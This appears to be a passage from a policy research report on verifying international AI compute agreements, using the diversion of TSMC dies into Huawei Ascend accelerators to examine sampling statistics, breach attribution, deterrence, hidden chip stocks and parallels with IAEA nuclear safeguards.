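If half of all accelerators contain diverted dies, testing five samples gives a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that does. If only 1 percent do, a 95 percent chance of finding one requires 299 samples. Epoch AI considers $20,000 a reasonable guess for the price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so 299 would cost about $6 million. A government could afford this, but it would also have to find that many chips for sale.

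TSMC dies were easy to find in the Ascend 910B because they were apparently common in it. If Huawei had used them in only 1 percent of its accelerators, a laboratory that opened ten would have had about a 10 percent chance of finding one.

These numbers assume that the laboratory makes no mistakes. When the true share is 10 percent, a laboratory that recognised only 80 percent of diverted dies would need 36 samples instead of 29. False alarms are a bigger problem when diverted dies are rare. Suppose 1 percent of accelerators contain them and the laboratory wrongly attributes dies in 1 percent of the others to TSMC. Among 299 samples, it would report about three real cases and three false ones, so a second laboratory would have to check each finding before anyone acted on it.

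Parshall uses the same kind of calculation for buildings. A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations, spread over groups of 16 Nvidia H100s, would need about 130 sites. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States use enough electricity to host such a group without standing out. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 130 within two years, if inspectors never overlooked the chips. These inspectors could choose from a list of all the sites, but a laboratory has to take the accelerators it can buy.

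### Why chips bought on the market are not a random sample

How a laboratory chose its samples matters a great deal for estimating what share of accelerators contain diverted dies, but not for proving that a diversion took place.

If a laboratory opens five accelerators and finds TSMC dies in all of them, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that more than about 55 percent of accelerators have TSMC dies. If the true share were 55 percent, the chance of finding them in all five would be 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent. To support a share above 99 percent with the same confidence, the laboratory would need to find TSMC dies in 299 accelerators in a row.

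Even this assumes random samples, and cards from one seller often come from the same production batch. Statisticians correct for such clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

Effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, m is the number of cards in each lot. The correlation ρ runs from 0, when cards in the same lot are no more alike than any others, to 1, when all the cards in a lot have dies from the same foundry. If a laboratory buys 30 cards in six lots of five and ρ is 0.8, the cards provide only about as much information as seven independent samples. If all 30 had TSMC dies, that would support a TSMC share above about 66 percent, whereas 30 independent samples would support one above 90 percent.

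A larger sample of accelerators bought on the market can still be unrepresentative, because Huawei decides which ones to sell and its customers decide which to resell. Accelerators in Huawei's own cloud service or in government facilities may never reach the market, and they could contain dies from a different foundry. The dies in the cards on sale were also made months or years earlier, so they don't show what factories are making now.

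Inspectors could avoid most of these problems if they had a register of chips and the right to pick any of them by serial number, as Shavit proposed. Their sample would then represent the registered chips, but not any the owner had left off the register.

### Attributing the breach

The factory that made a die is not necessarily responsible for a breach. TSMC made the Ascend dies, but by most accounts another company placed the order and presented the design as its own. If the dies had been made in breach of an agreement between states, suspicion would have fallen first on Taiwan, where the factory is.

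Before accusing another state of cheating, a government would also need to know whether that state's officials were involved. No public evidence shows whether anyone in the Chinese government knew about the diversion, and measuring the silicon could not show it.

Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to settle who is responsible for a violation. Cloud companies and host governments can usually notice a violation before an international inspector does, so an agreement could require them to report it. Suspicion would then fall on whoever they reported, or on them if they failed to report a violation. A similar duty could apply to foundries. TSMC did notify the authorities in October 2024, which would count in its favour. But it probably did so only after an outside laboratory had found the die, and reporting what others already know is weak evidence of good faith.

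Baker and colleagues propose increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate a particular point, demand more intrusive checks, ask for a temporary shutdown of some computers or impose a partial penalty. They could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as nuclear inspectors may. The Ascend case stalled at an early stage of this kind of process. Sophgo said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to clear its name, but nobody has published the report or TSMC's reply.

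An accused government could also dispute the sample. A laboratory destroys the chip it examines, and a chip bought from a reseller comes with little proof of where it has been. An agreement would therefore need rules, which commercial teardowns lack, for choosing and sealing samples with both sides present.

### Estimating its size

A teardown can help estimate what share of accelerators contain diverted dies. The total number of diverted dies also depends on how many accelerators exist and how many dies are still in storage.

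In the Ascend case, most of the dies were in storage. Patel and colleagues' figures imply that the accelerators Huawei shipped in 2024 contained about 560,000 logic dies. Even if TSMC had made all of them, they would be less than a fifth of the 2.9 million dies it is thought to have delivered. A laboratory that had examined every accelerator Huawei sold that year would still have underestimated the diversion by a factor of about five.

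Estimates of smuggling have a similar problem, because the known cases give only a minimum. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts documented cases that add up to the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate for the true total is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If 2.9 million TSMC dies were diverted, they would equal about 860,000 H100s at peak speed after packaging losses. This diversion may therefore have given China more computing power than all chip smuggling through 2025.

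Another diversion as large as Huawei's would still be hard to notice in estimates of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. The 90 percent range runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, which is wide enough to fit three diversions of that size.

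### The correction to estimates of Chinese capacity

The 910B teardown also changed what outsiders could infer about SMIC. Most analysts had believed that SMIC made the 910B's die, so they treated each 910B as evidence that China could make large AI chips domestically.

Anyone who credited SMIC with all the dies in Huawei's 2024 and 2025 Ascends could have overestimated its contribution fivefold or more. By the estimates given earlier, Huawei used nearly 2.5 million dies for those chips and needed at most about 500,000 of them from SMIC. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 156,000 wafers to make 2.5 million dies, or a third of two years' output at the capacity CSIS reported. It would have needed about 31,000 to make 500,000.

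This kind of mistake can also mislead policymakers. The controls on chipmaking equipment were holding China back more than Huawei's sales suggested, while the controls on foundries' customers were failing. Attributing all the dies to SMIC would have made the equipment controls look like a failure.

The teardown meant that Huawei's sales were no longer good evidence that SMIC could make such dies, but it did not show that SMIC couldn't. Analysts still disagree about whether SMIC made millions of dies for the 910 series or almost none, and both views are consistent with TechInsights finding TSMC dies in every chip it opened.

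The correction also goes out of date. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, four times the figure CSIS gave for early 2025. Epoch AI attributes the Ascend 950's dies to SMIC, and anyone who judged SMIC's present capacity by the 2024 teardown could underestimate it.

### How much the delay cost

Sophgo's orders began in 2023, but TSMC discovered the diversion only in October 2024, within days of TechInsights' analysis. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone had taken apart an accelerator containing the diverted dies.

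A teardown that stopped deliveries six months earlier would have kept about 830,000 dies from Huawei, enough for some 310,000 working 910Cs. This rough estimate assumes that TSMC delivered 2.9 million dies evenly over the 21 months from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 138,000 a month. Deliveries were probably uneven, so the true number could be higher or lower.

The discovery ended the supply, but Huawei kept the dies it already had and went on turning them into accelerators.

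How quickly inspectors need to find a violation depends on how fast the illicit chips lose their value. Parshall derives a deadline from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware value for money + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)

A developer who would need to train for longer than T does better to wait for better hardware and methods. Parshall uses the same rates to judge how fast secret computing loses its value. T would be about two years under a treaty that slowed AI research, but it is about four and a half months at today's rates. The Ascend discovery may have come just within the two-year deadline and long after the shorter one. Huawei's dies probably lost value more slowly than the formula suggests, because its customers had few alternatives. The 910C was still selling out in the summer of 2026.

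### Whether late discovery still deters

Late discovery can still be useful if the prospect of it discourages the next offender. Parshall gives a standard condition for this. A rational actor breaks the rules only if:

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Inspectors have to catch more than half of all violators to deter the next one if the penalty equals the gain, but a quarter is enough if the penalty is three times the gain.

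*Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) describes a recent settlement over controlled goods and software that the German company sold to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. The penalty was half the value of the sales and came in June 2026, up to six years after the first of them. If a fifth of the sales had been profit, a company considering the same deal would have come out ahead on average as long as its chance of being caught was below 29 percent. This calculation leaves out companies' fear for their reputation.

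Parshall's condition assumes that an offender who is caught loses the whole gain. Huawei did not, because it had already received the dies. If an offender keeps a share k of the gain after discovery, the condition becomes:

P(caught) < gain ÷ (penalty + (1 − k) × gain)

If the penalty equals the gain and the offender keeps half the gain when caught, inspectors now have to catch two-thirds of violators. If the offender keeps all of it, even catching every violator would not make the violation unprofitable. The United States also had few penalties left to impose on Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019.

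Suppliers have more to lose. TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion or more over about $500 million in sales. Sophgo lost access to TSMC, which it needed to make its own advanced chips. Late discovery is therefore more likely to deter foundries and established intermediaries than the final buyer or a company set up for a single order.

TSMC has tightened its checks, partly because new rules required it to. But almost a year after the discovery, Patel and colleagues believed Huawei was still obtaining other chips from TSMC through shell companies.

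### Dies from a state's own factories

TSMC could match the Ascend die to an order because it had made the die and kept the records. A die from an undeclared factory in China would match no order in the records of TSMC, Samsung or Intel. A laboratory could show that the die's dimensions did not fit TSMC's process, and perhaps that they resembled SMIC's. The laboratory could not determine how many more dies the factory had made or whether the factory had been declared.

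Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates chip plants, and they write that it is working with SMIC on process technology. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, after buying almost none two years earlier. If Huawei's plants use a process developed with SMIC, their dies may be hard to tell from SMIC's. The Sandia researchers could distinguish between two factories that made the same chip, but they had chips of known origin from both.

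The TSMC die exposed a breach because US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but a die made in China is not suspicious in itself. If an agreement limited how many chips China could make, a die made over the limit would look the same as a permitted one, so inspectors would have to compare production records with the number of chips in use, or check each die's identifier against a register.

Laboratories also cannot open chips that never leave their owner's control. Suppose a state declares 100,000 accelerators and keeps another 20,000 at a closed site. Inspectors could examine all 100,000 and find nothing wrong. In the sampling formula, p is zero for the chips they can reach, so a larger sample size n does not help.

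### Certifying that no hidden chips exist

Nobody can search every building in a country, so researchers propose a more indirect proof. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that inspectors could rule out large numbers of hidden chips by showing that they would have detected any attempt to make or divert them. This means covering several possibilities:

- A declared factory could make more chips than it reports.
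- A declared factory could use undeclared machines.
- A state could build an undeclared factory.
- Someone could remove chips from data centres, storage, transport or a site for destroying them.

The paper points out that small amounts on several routes add up. To rule out a total of 12,000 hidden chips across six routes, inspectors have to rule out about 2,000 on each. Baker and colleagues add that a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of detecting a violation on each of five routes and a 30 percent chance on the sixth, their overall chance is close to 30 percent.

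If a state has to buy its chips abroad, the production routes are fairly easy to monitor. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of only a few companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 plants that make such chips. It argues that tracking chips from the factory is more effective than searching for secret data centres, and that tracking key equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent secret production for years.

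This argument is weaker for China, where SMIC makes AI dies without EUV. Patel and colleagues write that an older ASML machine, the NXT:1980, can make 7 nm chips and that export rules still allow it into China, including some of SMIC's plants. An inventory of EUV machines would miss this production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes tracing critical manufacturing tools and components more generally, which would cover more of it. But many plants use the older lithography machines to make ordinary chips, so inspectors would have far more equipment to track.

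Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect a secret factory to be the main problem for now, because they think a plant able to make leading AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. This could change if smaller amounts of computing power became dangerous, but they think a secret factory would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for new construction and using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a plant has shut down.

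These methods would help with factories that nobody knows about, but SMIC's plants are well known. Outsiders lack reliable figures for how many good dies the plants make, and satellites cannot count them. Inspectors would need access to the plants and their records, or China would have to stop production there. This becomes more urgent as SMIC expands. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can go on producing them for much longer. It warns especially about a country that joins a treaty, builds up its chip industry and then withdraws.

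Chips that already exist are even harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to conceal them. They could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei could have equipped a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents with roughly a tenth of its TSMC dies. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of ownership records.

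Electricity records could reveal smaller sites, but Parshall's results assume that inspectors can trust the grid and meter data. That assumption is reasonable for a government enforcing rules at home, but less so when the state under inspection controls the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open the similar question of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Inspectors could also get information from people. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which can be used to look for hidden factories as well as hidden data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to leading AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing. A secret chip programme would need some of them, and their absence from other work might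 attract attention. It is uncertain how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about the programme and how loyal they are.

An article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and foreign policy, argues that each additional assurance from inspection may also expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves some uncertainty. Opponents of an agreement can then cite that uncertainty to demand still more inspection.

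In practice, inspectors could at best certify that the number of hidden chips is probably below some limit. Tracing dies to their factory could help them test a state's declaration. If a state declared that all its accelerators came from two named factories, inspectors could open a random sample from its data centres and check the dies. If all 299 dies in the sample matched, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the declared accelerators came from elsewhere. For a stock of 800,000, about as many Ascends as Huawei produced in 2025, 1 percent is 8,000 accelerators.

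### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors also deal with declared and undeclared activities separately. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how they audit the material that states declare and, under some agreements, also inspect certain non-nuclear sites, such as those next to a nuclear facility.

The closest parallel to the Ascend teardown is the IAEA's environmental sampling in Iran. In 2003 the agency wiped surfaces at Iranian sites and found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared. Iran had described its enrichment programme as home-grown, but then said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. Pakistan later provided parts for comparison, and in 2005 the IAEA concluded that the evidence tended to support a foreign origin for most of the particles.

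In both cases, physical evidence contradicted the official account, and investigators needed help from the country or company where the equipment was made. The particles could have meant that Iran had secretly produced highly enriched uranium, but tracing them abroad made this less likely and drew attention to a foreign supply network. Similarly, the TSMC die lowered estimates of what China had made itself and revealed an illicit supply from Taiwan.

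The comparison fails in three respects. Uranium particles spread and cling to surfaces, and the IAEA found some at a workshop that Iran had already renovated. Dies leave no such trace, so inspectors who arrived after the dies were removed would have nothing to examine. The composition of a uranium particle also shows how enriched the uranium is, which indicates what it could be used for, but the structure of a die doesn't show how its owner used it. Finally, the IAEA had a legal right to inspect Iranian sites, while TechInsights had to buy its evidence.

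The amount that matters is also more stable for nuclear material than for AI chips. For decades, the IAEA has treated 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a state to make a bomb. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the computing power needed for dangerous AI to fall as algorithms improve. A hidden stock of chips that was too small to matter when inspectors certified a country could therefore become dangerous later, even if no chips were added.
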